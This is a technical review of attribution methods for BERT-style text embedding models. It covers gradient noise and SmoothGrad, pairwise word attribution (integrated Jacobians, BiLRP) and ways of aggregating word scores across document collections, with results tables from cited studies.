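The most direct evidence on BERT-type models is a remark in an appendix to *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021). The paper tested BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each. Its classifiers average the final token vectors, as many embedding models do, and then add two more layers. At a noise level of 0.01, SmoothGrad gave almost the same scores as the plain gradient. Noise of that size moves a 768-coordinate vector by about 0.28. If the gradients fluctuated wildly over that distance, an average of ten of them should have differed clearly from the plain gradient. The gradients of these classifiers therefore seem much less noisy at small scales than those of the image network, although the paper gives no figure for the agreement.

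Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tried larger changes on models that predict the next word. They swapped nouns in ways that should not affect the model's reasoning, for example "nun" for "woman" and "son" for "boy" in a sentence about buying a gift, and correlated the word scores before and after the swap. They computed the scores as gradient times input, with 30 noisy samples for SmoothGrad. In the table, "number" means predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, and "gender" means predicting a pronoun. The QRNN, like the LSTM, is a recurrent network.

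| Model and task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, number | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, gender | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, number | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, gender | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| QRNN, number | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| QRNN, gender | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

For the transformer, a correlation of 0.37 after a harmless swap is poor, and smoothing helped considerably. It also helped in a test of whether the highest-scoring noun agreed with the predicted verb form, raising the transformer's pass rate on newspaper text from 0.55 to 0.84. For the recurrent networks, smoothing often made the scores less consistent. The transformer had 16 layers and generated text, so its results may not carry over to a six-layer embedding model scored with the norm.

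### Whether smoothing makes scores more faithful

Zafar and colleagues also ran a faithfulness test on four datasets with each of their four models. They replaced tokens with the "unknown" token, highest score first, until the classifier changed its answer. The better the ranking, the fewer replacements this takes. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, random order required replacing 62.3% of the tokens, the plain gradient norm 47.9%, SmoothGrad 46.7% and integrated gradients 43.6%. KernelSHAP, which removes groups of words and uses no gradients, required 26.6%.

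SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in ten combinations, tied in five and lost in one. But most gains were only one or two percentage points, and Zafar and colleagues had chosen the noise level that scored best on this same measure. The lowest level they could choose gave almost the same results as the plain gradient, so SmoothGrad was very unlikely to do worse. Noise explains little of the gap between the gradient and KernelSHAP.

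Zhang and colleagues found similarly small and uneven effects with averaged vectors. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise relations between named entities and measured how well the attribution scores ranked the entities' words above other words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smoothing raised the result from 0.949 to 0.960 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.670 to 0.664 on the other. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on SST-2, it raised the correlation with human ratings of each word's sentiment from 0.441 to 0.484. These tests measure agreement with human judgement, which isn't the same as faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues also ran a masking test on a BERT model that predicts computer prices, and SmoothGrad showed no consistent advantage over the plain gradient.

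Their own method, LAFA, instead finds similar, or neighbouring, texts and adds the scores of similar words in them to each word's score. This raised the 0.670 to 0.724. However, LAFA adds squared norms, so the upward bias remains. The improvement may come from the neighbours' vocabulary rather than from less noise, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uninformative neighbours can mislead.

Chiang and Lee found no improvement from averaging norms. They compared scores from a BERT sentiment classifier with the words people had marked in 100 SST-2 sentences under seven sets of instructions. Agreement was 0.39 to 0.42 for the plain gradient and 0.40 to 0.43 for the smoothed version. We would expect this result either if averaging norms removes no noise or if there was little noise to remove.

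Differences this small are hard to interpret. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues compared five measures of faithfulness across many models and attribution methods, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.58. A method that gains one point on one measure could easily lose on another.

None of these studies measured gradient noise in an embedding model. Measuring it would take only $K$ forward and backward passes per text, each with a different small disturbance to the input vectors. After confirming that the similarity hardly changes, one would divide $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$ by the average of the $\lVert g_k \rVert^2$ for each token. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients agree and about $1/K$ if they are pure noise. With $K = 25$, the ratio in the earlier example would be about 0.15 for the word with a true norm of 0.1 and about 0.04 for the word with a true norm of 0. If the ratio is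 near 1 for most tokens in real documents, smoothing is unnecessary.

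## Attributing a similarity score to pairs of words

Even a noise-free list of word scores can misdescribe a similarity, because a word in one text raises or lowers the similarity only through what it meets in the other. Take the texts "hotels in Paris" and "trains from Paris to Rome", and suppose that four pairs of words account for the whole similarity of 0.2:

| | Paris | Rome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
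| hotels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Paris | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

When each word in the first text is scored separately, "hotels" gets all the credit and "Paris" gets none. The two mentions of "Paris" form the strongest positive pair in the table, but the negative score for "Paris" and "Rome" cancels it. Opitz and colleagues therefore call for methods that score pairs of words.

### From two Jacobians to a matrix

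Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the case where the embedding is a linear function of the input. If each text's embedding were the sum of its token vectors multiplied by a matrix $W$, the similarity would be

$$u \cdot v = \sum_i \sum_j (W x_i) \cdot (W x'_j),$$

where $x_i$ is a token vector of the first text and $x'_j$ one of the second. Every term contains one token from each text, and no term belongs to a single token.

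BERT is not linear, but derivatives give a local version of the same formula. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $u$ with respect to $x_i$, and $J'_j$ the Jacobian of $v$ with respect to $x'_j$. Since $u$ depends only on the first text and $v$ only on the second,

$$\frac{\partial^2 (u \cdot v)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_j} = J_i^\top J'_j .$$

The left side is a second derivative, but the right side needs only first derivatives of each embedding. Multiplying by the two input vectors gives a score for the pair:

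$$A_{ij} = x_i^\top J_i^\top J'_j\, x'_j = t_i \cdot t'_j, \qquad t_i = J_i x_i, \quad t'_j = J'_j x'_j .$$

Each token thus gets a vector $t_i$ with the same number of dimensions as the embedding. This vector gives the direction in which the embedding moves as the token's input vector gets longer. The pair's score is positive if the two tokens move their embeddings in similar directions.

Eberle and colleagues call this method "Hessian × Product". It extends gradient times input to pairs of words and has the same weaknesses, including gradient noise. The scores add up to the similarity if doubling the input doubles the embedding. BERT's first layer normalisation cancels the doubling, so if $x_i$ is the full input vector, $J_i x_i$ and every pair score are zero, apart from rounding errors. The two main remedies, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP, keep the dot product $t_i \cdot t'_j$ but compute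 the token vectors differently.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to models that embed two texts separately with the same network. Their method has six steps:

1. Take a sequence of padding tokens, as long as the text, as the reference input (the baseline).
2. Subtract the reference's embedding from the text's embedding, so that the reference itself gets the zero vector.
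3. Compare embeddings by their dot product instead of their cosine, because the zero vector has no direction and can't be rescaled to length one.
4. Fine-tune the model with these changes in place.
5. Move the token vectors from the reference to the real text in $N$ equal steps, compute the Jacobian at each step, and average the results to get $\bar J_i$.
6. Set $t_i = \bar J_i (x_i - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the reference vector, do the same for the other text, and take the dot products.

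Completeness holds for each coordinate of the embedding separately, so the vectors $t_i$ add up to the shifted embedding $e$ of the first text, and the $t'_j$ add up to the shifted embedding $e'$ of the second. Therefore

$$\sum_i \sum_j t_i \cdot t'_j = \Bigl(\sum_i t_i\Bigr) \cdot \Bigl(\sum_j t'_j\Bigr) = e \cdot e' .$$

The pair scores sum to the model's score, apart from a measurable error from using a finite number of steps. This guarantee covers only the total, and many different matrices of pair scores have the same total.

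Fine-tuning is necessary because subtracting a vector from both embeddings changes their dot product and cosine. Möller and colleagues trained each model with and without the changes on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and measured the rank correlation between the model's similarity scores and the human ratings (100 is perfect). S-MPNet and S-distilRoBERTa were already sentence embedding models, while RoBERTa was not.

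| Model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distilRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

They call the best model's drop from 87.6 to 85.9 modest, but both figures use cosine. The pair scores add up to the dot product, which reaches only 82.6, so getting an exact breakdown of the number that ranks the results means losing five points.

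### Which layer the pairs come from

The path can start from the token vectors at any layer, and later layers need fewer steps. For S-MPNet, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005 at layer nine, while layer seven needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. For the adjusted RoBERTa, the error was about 0.01 even at the input vectors.

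For the most accurate model, the method gives reliable totals only at layers where each vector already mixes many words. Brunner and colleagues found that after the sixth layer of plain BERT, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of only 14.4% of the vector's total sensitivity. A cell labelled "coffee–coffee" at layer nine is a score for the two vectors at the positions of "coffee", which also mix in other words.

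The choice of layer also changes the signs. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of S-MPNet's pair scores were negative at layer 11, but only about 5% were at the output. In one example, "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. It contributes negatively at layers seven and 11, and the output scores miss this entirely. With average pooling the Jacobian at the output is trivial, and the pair score reduces to

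$$A_{ij} = \frac{(h_i - r_i) \cdot (h'_j - r'_j)}{n\,n'},$$

where $h_i$ and $r_i$ are now final token vectors, and $n$ and $n'$ are the lengths of the two texts. This is just a comparison of shifted final vectors, so at the output the gradient adds nothing to a table of token similarities.

### A few strong pairs rarely explain the score

Möller and colleagues sorted the scores in each matrix by absolute value and added them up, starting with the largest. The top 5% of word pairs summed to 77% of the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. So for many sentence pairs, the cells that stand out in a heatmap add up to far more than the prediction, or to a negative number. Some of this spread may come from dissimilar sentences, where a prediction close to zero makes the percentage very large.

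Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points required at least 78% of the pairs, which is 312 of the 400 token pairs for two sentences of 20 tokens each. The strongest pairs mostly involved nouns and verbs, but accurately accounting for the prediction required most of the tokens and parts of speech. Token scores were averaged into word scores for this analysis. Adding them instead would have kept the total equal to the prediction.

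### Models that nobody has modified

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, a group with the same first author, dropped the fine-tuning. They applied the method to CLIP, a family of models that embed images and captions in one space. Without the shift, the pair scores for inputs $a$ and $b$ with references $r_a$ and $r_b$ add up to

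$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b),$$

which is close to $f(a,b)$ only if the other three terms are close to zero. That may be reasonable for a black image and a caption of padding tokens. It can't be right for a text embedding model with two padding references of equal length, because the references are then identical and have a cosine of 1. If two texts have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the padding, the pair scores add up to 1.2. They still describe something real, namely how far the two embeddings move away from the padding's embedding in the same direction, but they are not shares of 0.8. Computing the three extra terms takes two more embeddings and shows the size of the gap.

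Opitz and colleagues write that approximate scores for unmodified models correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, but they give no figure.

The CLIP experiments provide evidence about signs. In photographs with two kinds of object, the score between an object's name and its own region was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the name and the other object's region was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues also replaced the correct object in 100 captions with a plausible wrong one, which lowered the score between that word and the object's region 95.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% on a second set of captions generated from templates. Negative pair scores therefore often indicate real mismatches in CLIP. No comparable test exists for a BERT-style text model.

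### BiLRP for transformers

BiLRP computes the token vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation, passing each embedding coordinate's value back through the network separately. Eberle and colleagues introduced it for image models and first tested it on a network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The plain second-derivative method found the matches but also produced spurious negative scores. BiLRP removed most of these with a setting that favours positive contributions.

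Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to transformers using the rules of Ali and colleagues, which treat the normalisers as constants. They tested it on a noun-counting task, in which a correct matrix has positive scores where the same noun appears in both texts and zeros elsewhere. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with that matrix, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of token embeddings and 0.62 for the plain second-derivative method.

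The token embeddings matched identical words of every kind, while the plain method concentrated on nouns but produced many negative scores. BiLRP focused on nouns more closely and produced fewer negative scores. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the model, which had a typical error of about 0.9 nouns on new sentences (the square root of the mean squared error, 0.87). Because the correct matrix has no negative entries, the test counts every negative score as a mistake and can't show whether BiLRP detects a real mismatch.

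Their second test used ordinary sentence pairs. They summed each token's pair scores, then rebuilt the sentence by adding tokens from the highest score to the lowest, measuring the distance between the partial sentence's embedding and the full sentence's. Across the models and datasets, this distance shrank fastest with BiLRP. The result supports BiLRP's ranking of single tokens but provides little evidence about its pair scores, because summing them discards which tokens were paired and the distance involves only one text.

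### Nouns, verbs and separators

Vasileiou and Eberle then added up BiLRP scores by part of speech over 1,379 sentence pairs. The correlation in the table is with human ratings.

| Model and pooling | Correlation | Pairs with the largest positive totals |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first token | 20.3 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–separator |
| BERT, average | 47.3 | separator–separator, noun–noun, noun–verb |
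| Sentence-BERT, average | 84.7 | noun–noun, noun–separator, noun–verb |

In plain BERT with average pooling, the separator tokens that the model adds to every text contributed the most in total to the similarity score. Since all texts have them, their contribution does little to distinguish similar texts from dissimilar ones. It was much smaller in Sentence-BERT, where verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs contributed more than in plain BERT.

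Nouns and verbs dominate both in this analysis and in that of Möller and colleagues, which is encouraging given how different the methods are. But the total for each kind of pair grows with the number of pairs, and nouns are common. Dividing each total by its number of pairs would show whether a typical noun pair matters more than a typical pair of another kind.

The pair scores also helped to diagnose errors. When both sentences were in the same language, multilingual BERT and single-language BERT models had correlations of 47.3 to 58.5 with human ratings. For pairs in different languages, multilingual BERT reached only 24.8 to 35.5. Noun–noun and verb–verb matches contributed less in English–German pairs than in English-only pairs. In some examples, mismatched quantities such as "two" and "three" also received weight. On biomedical sentences, BERT and Sentence-BERT relied mainly on repeated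 or closely related words, such as "leukemia" in both texts. All three models tested on these sentences were worst at recognising low similarity.

### Cost, guarantees and sign

| | Integrated Jacobians | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes for two texts, 768 coordinates | 1,536 per step | 1,536 |
| Change to the model | Fine-tuning, for exact totals | None, only the backward pass |
| Sum of the pair scores | Equals the score, with a measurable error | Near the score, with a gap from the biases |
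| Where pairs are usually scored | A late layer | The input tokens |
| Evidence on negative scores | Supportive for CLIP | None, because the noun task has no negative answers |

Vasileiou and Eberle report a runtime of about two minutes per sentence pair on an older 12 GB graphics card. Using 50 integration steps would require 50 times as many passes, although passes that stop at a late layer are shorter. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation for an image model by projecting its output onto 100 random dimensions.

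In both methods, the vectors $t_i$ in the formula $A_{ij} = t_i \cdot t'_j$ depend only on their own text, so one can compute them once per document and reuse them for every query. Each vector $t_i = J_i x_i$ is also the effect of a single input change on all the output coordinates, which forward-mode differentiation computes in one pass. A 20-token sentence therefore takes 20 passes instead of 768.

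For an unmodified BERT-style model, BiLRP is the better first choice because it needs less computation, scores the input tokens and has passed a test on text with known answers. Integrated Jacobians are preferable when the total has to be exact and fine-tuning is acceptable. The noun-matching task did not include integrated Jacobians, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods' accuracy on text.

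### What the sum over a row discards

With exact pair scores, adding up a row of the matrix gives

$$\sum_j t_i \cdot t'_j = t_i \cdot e',$$

which is the ordinary integrated-gradients score of token $i$ when the second text stays fixed. A single-word score is therefore a row sum, and it can't distinguish a word that matches nothing from one whose match and mismatch cancel, like "Paris" in the opening example.

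*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on CLIP. Each test combined four photographs into one image and paired it with a caption naming one to four of the objects. The table shows the share of the total absolute score that had the right sign. The right sign is positive between a word and the object it names, and negative elsewhere. Random scores get 0.25.

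| Method | Scores | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Single | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | Single | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | Pairs | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | Pairs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Single scores fall almost to chance with four objects, partly because a single score cannot show which word belongs to which object. Users still read heatmaps as if they showed this.

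In the same study, integrated Jacobians ranked parts of the image and caption poorly in tests that removed or restored those parts in order of importance. Baniecki and colleagues say this is because the method leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within one input. In an unmodified model, the terms $f(a,r_b)$ and $f(r_a,b)$ contain such single-token effects. Pairs within a text matter for phrases like "not good", where "not" changes what "good" contributes but the matrix has no cell for that pair.

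Their own method, FIxLIP, includes these effects and uses no gradients. It masks random subsets of tokens in both inputs and fits

$$\text{similarity} \approx c_0 + \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}$$

to the results, with sums over the tokens left unmasked. Because the model embeds the two inputs separately, 1,000 masked versions of each give a million similarities from only 2,000 embeddings. If each token stays unmasked with probability $p$, the matching single score is $c_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$, so users can still get a word list from the pairs. The same trick should work for two texts, but the experiments covered only images with captions.

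### Other units than word pairs

Some work still scores tokens individually rather than in pairs. Fan and colleagues hold the correct item and the closest wrong item fixed, and subtract each token's score for the wrong item from its score for the correct one. The difference shows which item the token supports more, but not which part of that item it is matched with.

*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) explains similarity by marking the phrases that make two sentences differ. It provides a dataset in which roughly half the sentence pairs contain no such phrase. The dataset's annotations could help test negative pair scores on text, although they record differences that people see, which a model may ignore.

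In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that word pairs are too fine-grained to separate the ideas behind a match. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and have a language model describe each feature. For a question about Marx's theory of profit, the features shared with a relevant passage included "Surplus value and capitalist profit". Removing the shared features from the document's embedding lowered its similarity to the query on all seven datasets. The average drop was larger than with a standard sparse autoencoder.

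These features describe whole embeddings, so they don't show which words activated them, but gradients could. In the usual design, an active feature's strength is the dot product of the embedding with a fixed direction, plus a constant. A single backward pass would therefore score every word for a feature that already has a description.

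## Combining word scores across documents

Someone with a thousand documents usually wants one list of words for the whole collection, but a backward pass scores only the tokens of one text. Producing the list takes three steps: combining the scores of a word's tokens into one score for each occurrence, combining the occurrences in a document into one score for that document, and combining the document scores into one score for the collection. Different choices at the last two steps can produce lists with no words in common.

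### From occurrences to a list

Within a document, one can take the mean, the maximum or the sum over a word's occurrences. Gradients also allow a choice with a clearer meaning. All copies of a word share one vector in the vocabulary table, so the derivative of the target with respect to that shared vector is the sum of the gradient vectors $g_{w,d,j}$ at the copies. Its length,

$$S_{w,d} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{j} g_{w,d,j} \Bigr\rVert ,$$

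measures how strongly the target responds to a small change of word $w$ throughout document $d$. If two copies have opposite gradients, they rightly cancel, because changing both copies in the same way has no first-order effect.

For the collection, let $s_{w,d,j}$ be the score of the $j$-th occurrence, $N_w$ the total number of occurrences, $D_w$ the set of documents that contain the word, and $Z_d$ a number that measures the overall size of the scores in document $d$. The main options are these:

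| Corpus score | Formula | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_{d,j} s_{w,d,j}$ | frequent words |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{d,j} s_{w,d,j}$ | rare words |
| Mean magnitude | $\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{d,j} \lvert s_{w,d,j} \rvert$ | rare words and noisy ones |
| Top-$n$ share | documents with $w$ among their top $n$ words, divided by $\lvert D_w \rvert$ | rare words and words in short documents |
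| Scaled mean | $\frac{1}{\lvert D_w \rvert}\sum_{d \in D_w} S_{w,d}/Z_d$ | rare words |

Suppose "the" occurs 100 times across the documents with a score of 0.1 each time, and "asbestos" occurs twice with a score of 0.9 each time. Summing the scores ranks "the" first, with 10 against 1.8, while averaging them ranks "asbestos" first, with 0.9 against 0.1.

A word's mean score also depends on whether the mean is taken over occurrences or over documents. Suppose a word occurs 50 times in one long report with a score of 0.1, and once in each of ten other documents with a score of 0.6. Its mean over occurrences is 0.18, because 50 of the 60 occurrences come from the long report. Averaging within each document first, then across the 11 documents, gives 0.55.

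Signed scores can cancel when averaged across documents. A word that scores +0.8 in one document and −0.8 in another has a mean score of 0 but a mean magnitude of 0.8. If the target is similarity to one fixed query, the zero fairly summarizes the word's net effect but hides that both documents depend on it. If each document has its own target, such as similarity to its own topic, the signs describe effects on different targets, so their average is meaningless. Averaging magnitudes avoids the cancellation, but noise keeps that average above zero even for a word with no effect, however many documents are included.

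One can keep both pieces of information. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) does this for passages of a language model's written reasoning. One measure is the sum of the absolute integrated-gradients scores in a passage, scaled by the square root of its length, and another is how consistently those scores share a sign. Both ideas carry over to the occurrences of a word. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{N_w}$ gives 1.0 for "the" and 1.27 for "asbestos", a compromise between the sum and the mean. A simple measure of consistency is

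$$\frac{\bigl\lvert \sum_{d,j} s_{w,d,j} \bigr\rvert}{\sum_{d,j} \lvert s_{w,d,j} \rvert},$$

which is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel.

### Frequent words and rare words

Ranking words by their mean score favors rare words, largely by chance. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is 0.03 for 100 independent occurrences and 0.21 for two. A large collection contains thousands of words that occur only once or twice. If 1,000 words with two occurrences each all had the same true score, the highest of their means would typically exceed that score by about 0.7 by chance alone.

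Both biases appear in real word lists. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied classifiers for tweets and short product reviews. They used Anchor, a method that doesn't use gradients and marks a word as an anchor if the classifier nearly always keeps its decision when that word stays and random substitutes replace other words. The table shows the top six words for toy reviews that a classifier labelled genuine rather than spam.

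| Ranking | First six words |
|---|---|
| Number of times the word was an anchor | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to |
| Share of its occurrences that were anchors | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone |
| Compromise | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it |

The compromise comes from a simple probability model in which some anchors are mistakes. Let $A^+_w$ be the number of times a word was an anchor and $A^-_w$ the number of times it wasn't. If half of all anchors are mistakes, which is the setting they used, the score is

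$$q_w = 2\,\frac{A^+_w}{\sum_{w'} A^+_{w'}} - \frac{A^-_w}{\sum_{w'} A^-_{w'}} ,$$

or twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors.

Mor and colleagues then removed the top 20 words of each list from the documents, one by one, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The ranking by share did worst, while the count and the compromise did about equally well. So this test gives no reason to prefer the compromise over the count, and their case for it is based on reading the lists. The test also favours frequent words, since removing a word found in three documents changes only those three.

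They also wrote short sentences around top words and added them to documents of the opposite class. Adding a sentence with "disappointed" lowered a classifier's accuracy by 32%, while the same sentence with "unsatisfied" lowered it by 2%. This is better evidence that the listed words matter to the classifier, although they wrote the sentences by hand and tried only a few.

The formula also works for gradients, with each document's top 20 words in place of its anchors. A hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, each with 100 different words, would have 20,000 top-20 places.

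| Word | Documents with the word | Documents with it in the top 20 | Share | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 | 0.0044 |
| asbestos | 60 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.0054 |
| lollies | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The word "the" ranks first by count, "lollies" by share, and "asbestos", narrowly, by the compromise score. If the scores were random, "the" would reach the top 20 in 200 documents and have a compromise score of 0.01, the highest of the three words. The formula therefore reduces but does not remove the bias towards frequent words, which is consistent with "not", "but" and "it" appearing in the real list.

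A simpler rule works better on the invented collection. Dropping words found in fewer than five documents and ranking the rest by share puts "asbestos" far ahead of "the". Mor and colleagues also dropped words with fewer than five occurrences, along with common function words, when speeding up their method, and reported a negligible loss of quality.

### Scores on different scales

Averaging word scores over documents assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same in each of them. Average pooling breaks this assumption, because the derivative at each final token vector contains the factor $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The direct effect of "asbestos" in a 200-token text is therefore about a tenth of its direct effect in a 20-token text. The ratio of the total effects can differ, because the word also affects the vectors of other tokens through attention. The smaller score is correct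 for the longer text, but short texts count for much more in an average of raw scores.

Saturation at the output similarly reduces the weight of the closest matches. Dividing each document's scores by $Z_d$ removes any factor that all its words share, including both of these. The result still depends on the choice of $Z_d$, as the table shows for a text whose tokens all have the same score.

| Divisor $Z_d$ | Scaled score, 20 tokens | Scaled score, 200 tokens |
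|---|---|---|
| Sum of magnitudes | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| L2 norm of the scores | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the sum brings back the full tenfold effect of length, and dividing by the L2 norm brings back part of it. The maximum depends on a single token, which may be a separator, so the root mean square is the safer divisor.

Scaling removes the original size of a document's scores, so scores of 4 and 1 become indistinguishable from scores of 0.004 and 0.001. If the second document is nearly a copy of the text it is compared with, its scores may be little more than rounding errors, but scaling still gives them full weight. Scaling also can't correct for saturation inside the network, which affects words unequally.

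The scale of scores can also differ greatly between models. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) computed integrated gradients for four BERT-type classifiers on two legal tasks. In the harder task, the classifier chose which of five summaries matched a cited ruling. A text's token scores summed to −3.53 on average for the general BERT model and −0.05 for one of the models trained on legal text. A list that pooled their raw scores would mostly reflect the general model.

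Belew plotted the distribution of each frequent token's scores across the examples instead of averaging them. Most scores were close to zero. The rest tended to be negative, most visibly for "the" and "a", while "court" was more balanced. Unlike a mean, such a plot can distinguish a word with many small scores from one with a few large ones.

The tendency toward negative scores may have little to do with the words themselves. By completeness, a negative sum of token scores means that the model's output was higher for the baseline than for the real text. The average sum was negative for all four models on the harder task, so tokens had to score negatively on average, whatever the words were. Belew used only a zero baseline and says that choosing a better one is important remaining work.

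Counting how often a word reaches the top $n$ avoids the problem of scale because it uses only ranks. Some evidence suggests that keeping only the top scores also reduces dilution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies the related problem of finding the training documents behind a language model's output, where a document's score is an average over its tokens. In one experiment, averaging all the tokens recovered 1% of the right documents, while averaging only each document's ten highest scores recovered 30%. For most of the methods tested, though, this selection brought only small gains unless it was combined with a change to the function being differentiated.

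Taking a fixed number $n$ of top words from each document makes the results depend on document length again. The top 20 words are 80% of a 25-word text but 4% of a 500-word text, so most words in the short text make the list. Taking the top 10% of each document's words avoids this.

### One spelling, several uses

A corpus list has one row for "bank", even if half the documents are about rivers. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found a clear case of this with a piece of a word. They averaged the token vectors of a pre-trained BERT, excluding the special first token, and trained small classifiers on the average to predict grammatical properties such as the tense of the main verb. Their score for token $i$ was

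$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}} \cdot h_i ,$$

where $y$ is the classifier's output for the correct answer, $h_i$ the token's vector at the layer under study and $h_{\text{avg}}$ the average of those vectors. Because they differentiated with respect to the average, the factor $1/n$ does not appear. They normalised the scores, took absolute values and ranked only tokens that occurred more than 128 times.

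The word piece "##s", which ends both present-tense verbs and plural nouns, ranked near the top for verb tense and for whether the object was plural. When Mohebbi and colleagues plotted its vectors, the two uses formed separate groups in BERT's higher layers, so its single entry in the list combined uses that the model represents differently.

They also retrained the classifiers on a tenth of the data. The average correlation between the new and old scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 across tasks, which suggests that the pattern comes mainly from BERT's vectors rather than from the small classifiers. The setup is close to an embedding model with average pooling, but the scores belong to vectors inside BERT rather than to the input words, and those vectors already combine information from several words.

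Grouping a word's occurrences before combining their scores can separate its different uses. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that detects machine-written messages to customer service, using scores based on Shapley values instead of gradients. It builds a separate list for each kind of act in a message, such as stating the preferred area for a hotel. In a collection of embeddings, the obvious groups are topics or clusters. Each group has fewer occurrences of a word, so its means are less stable.

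### Word clouds on a map of documents

Most corpus-level studies explain classifiers, but Liu, North and Faust (2024) applied gradients to text embeddings in *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings*. They embedded each document with BERT and placed it on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE or MDS, which is designed to preserve distances. They then differentiated each document's two map coordinates with respect to its words.

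The method uses versions of both mapping algorithms adapted to PyTorch, so the backward pass runs through the map calculation itself and no separate network is needed to approximate the map. It takes two backward passes per document, at about a second each, so 10,000 documents would take about five and a half hours.

The two derivatives for a word, $\partial \phi_1/\partial w_j$ and $\partial \phi_2/\partial w_j$, form an arrow on the map, and the word's score is the arrow's length. The direction should show where the word pulls the document, but Liu and colleagues found the directions less consistent and dependent on the particular instance, so they used only the length. Their notation may explain the inconsistency. It treats the word $w_j$ as a single number, but BERT represents it by a vector of 768 numbers, and they do not specify how they reduce the 768 derivatives per map axis to one.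 The value and sign of a sum or mean would depend on the arbitrary axes of the input space. A norm would make both components positive, so every arrow would point to the upper right.

They built the word cloud from the lengths:

1. Keep the 20 words with the longest arrows in each document.
2. For each word, collect the documents that kept it.
3. Place the word at the average position of those documents, weighted by how often it occurs in each.
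4. Set its size according to its aggregated arrow length.
5. Drop instances in which a word occurs only once in a document, and where several words share a position, show only the strongest.

The size in step 4 seems to be a sum, because Liu and colleagues take large words to be both frequent and influential. A reader of the cloud can't tell which of the two made a word large. The average position can also mislead, since a word that matters in two distant clusters ends up in the empty space between them. Liu and colleagues mention splitting such words into subgroups as a possible extension.

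The evidence consists of three usage scenarios. The first maps articles about COVID-19 in four categories: cancer, kidney disease, smoking and neurological disorders. With plain BERT, neither the documents nor the words formed a clear pattern. After BERT was fine-tuned to separate the categories, the map had four clusters, and words such as "smoking", "kidney" and "cancer" appeared near the matching ones. For one article about smoking, the strongest words changed from "religion" and "COVID" to "smoking" and "smoke". These results are plausible, but a simple count of words typical of each category would probably have given the clusters the same names.

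The second scenario compared MDS with t-SNE on news articles about sport and technology. Both maps featured "tennis" and "Microsoft", but "tennis" was more dominant with t-SNE, while "slovakia" and "champion" stood out with MDS. In the third scenario, Liu and colleagues built the clouds from BERT's attention values instead of gradients and got the same words for both maps. They treat this as a weakness of attention, but the result was almost inevitable because BERT computes its attention values before the map exists. The comparison confirms that the gradient scores depend on the map, but noise that changed from one map to the next would also depend on it. Running t-SNE twice from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is noise.

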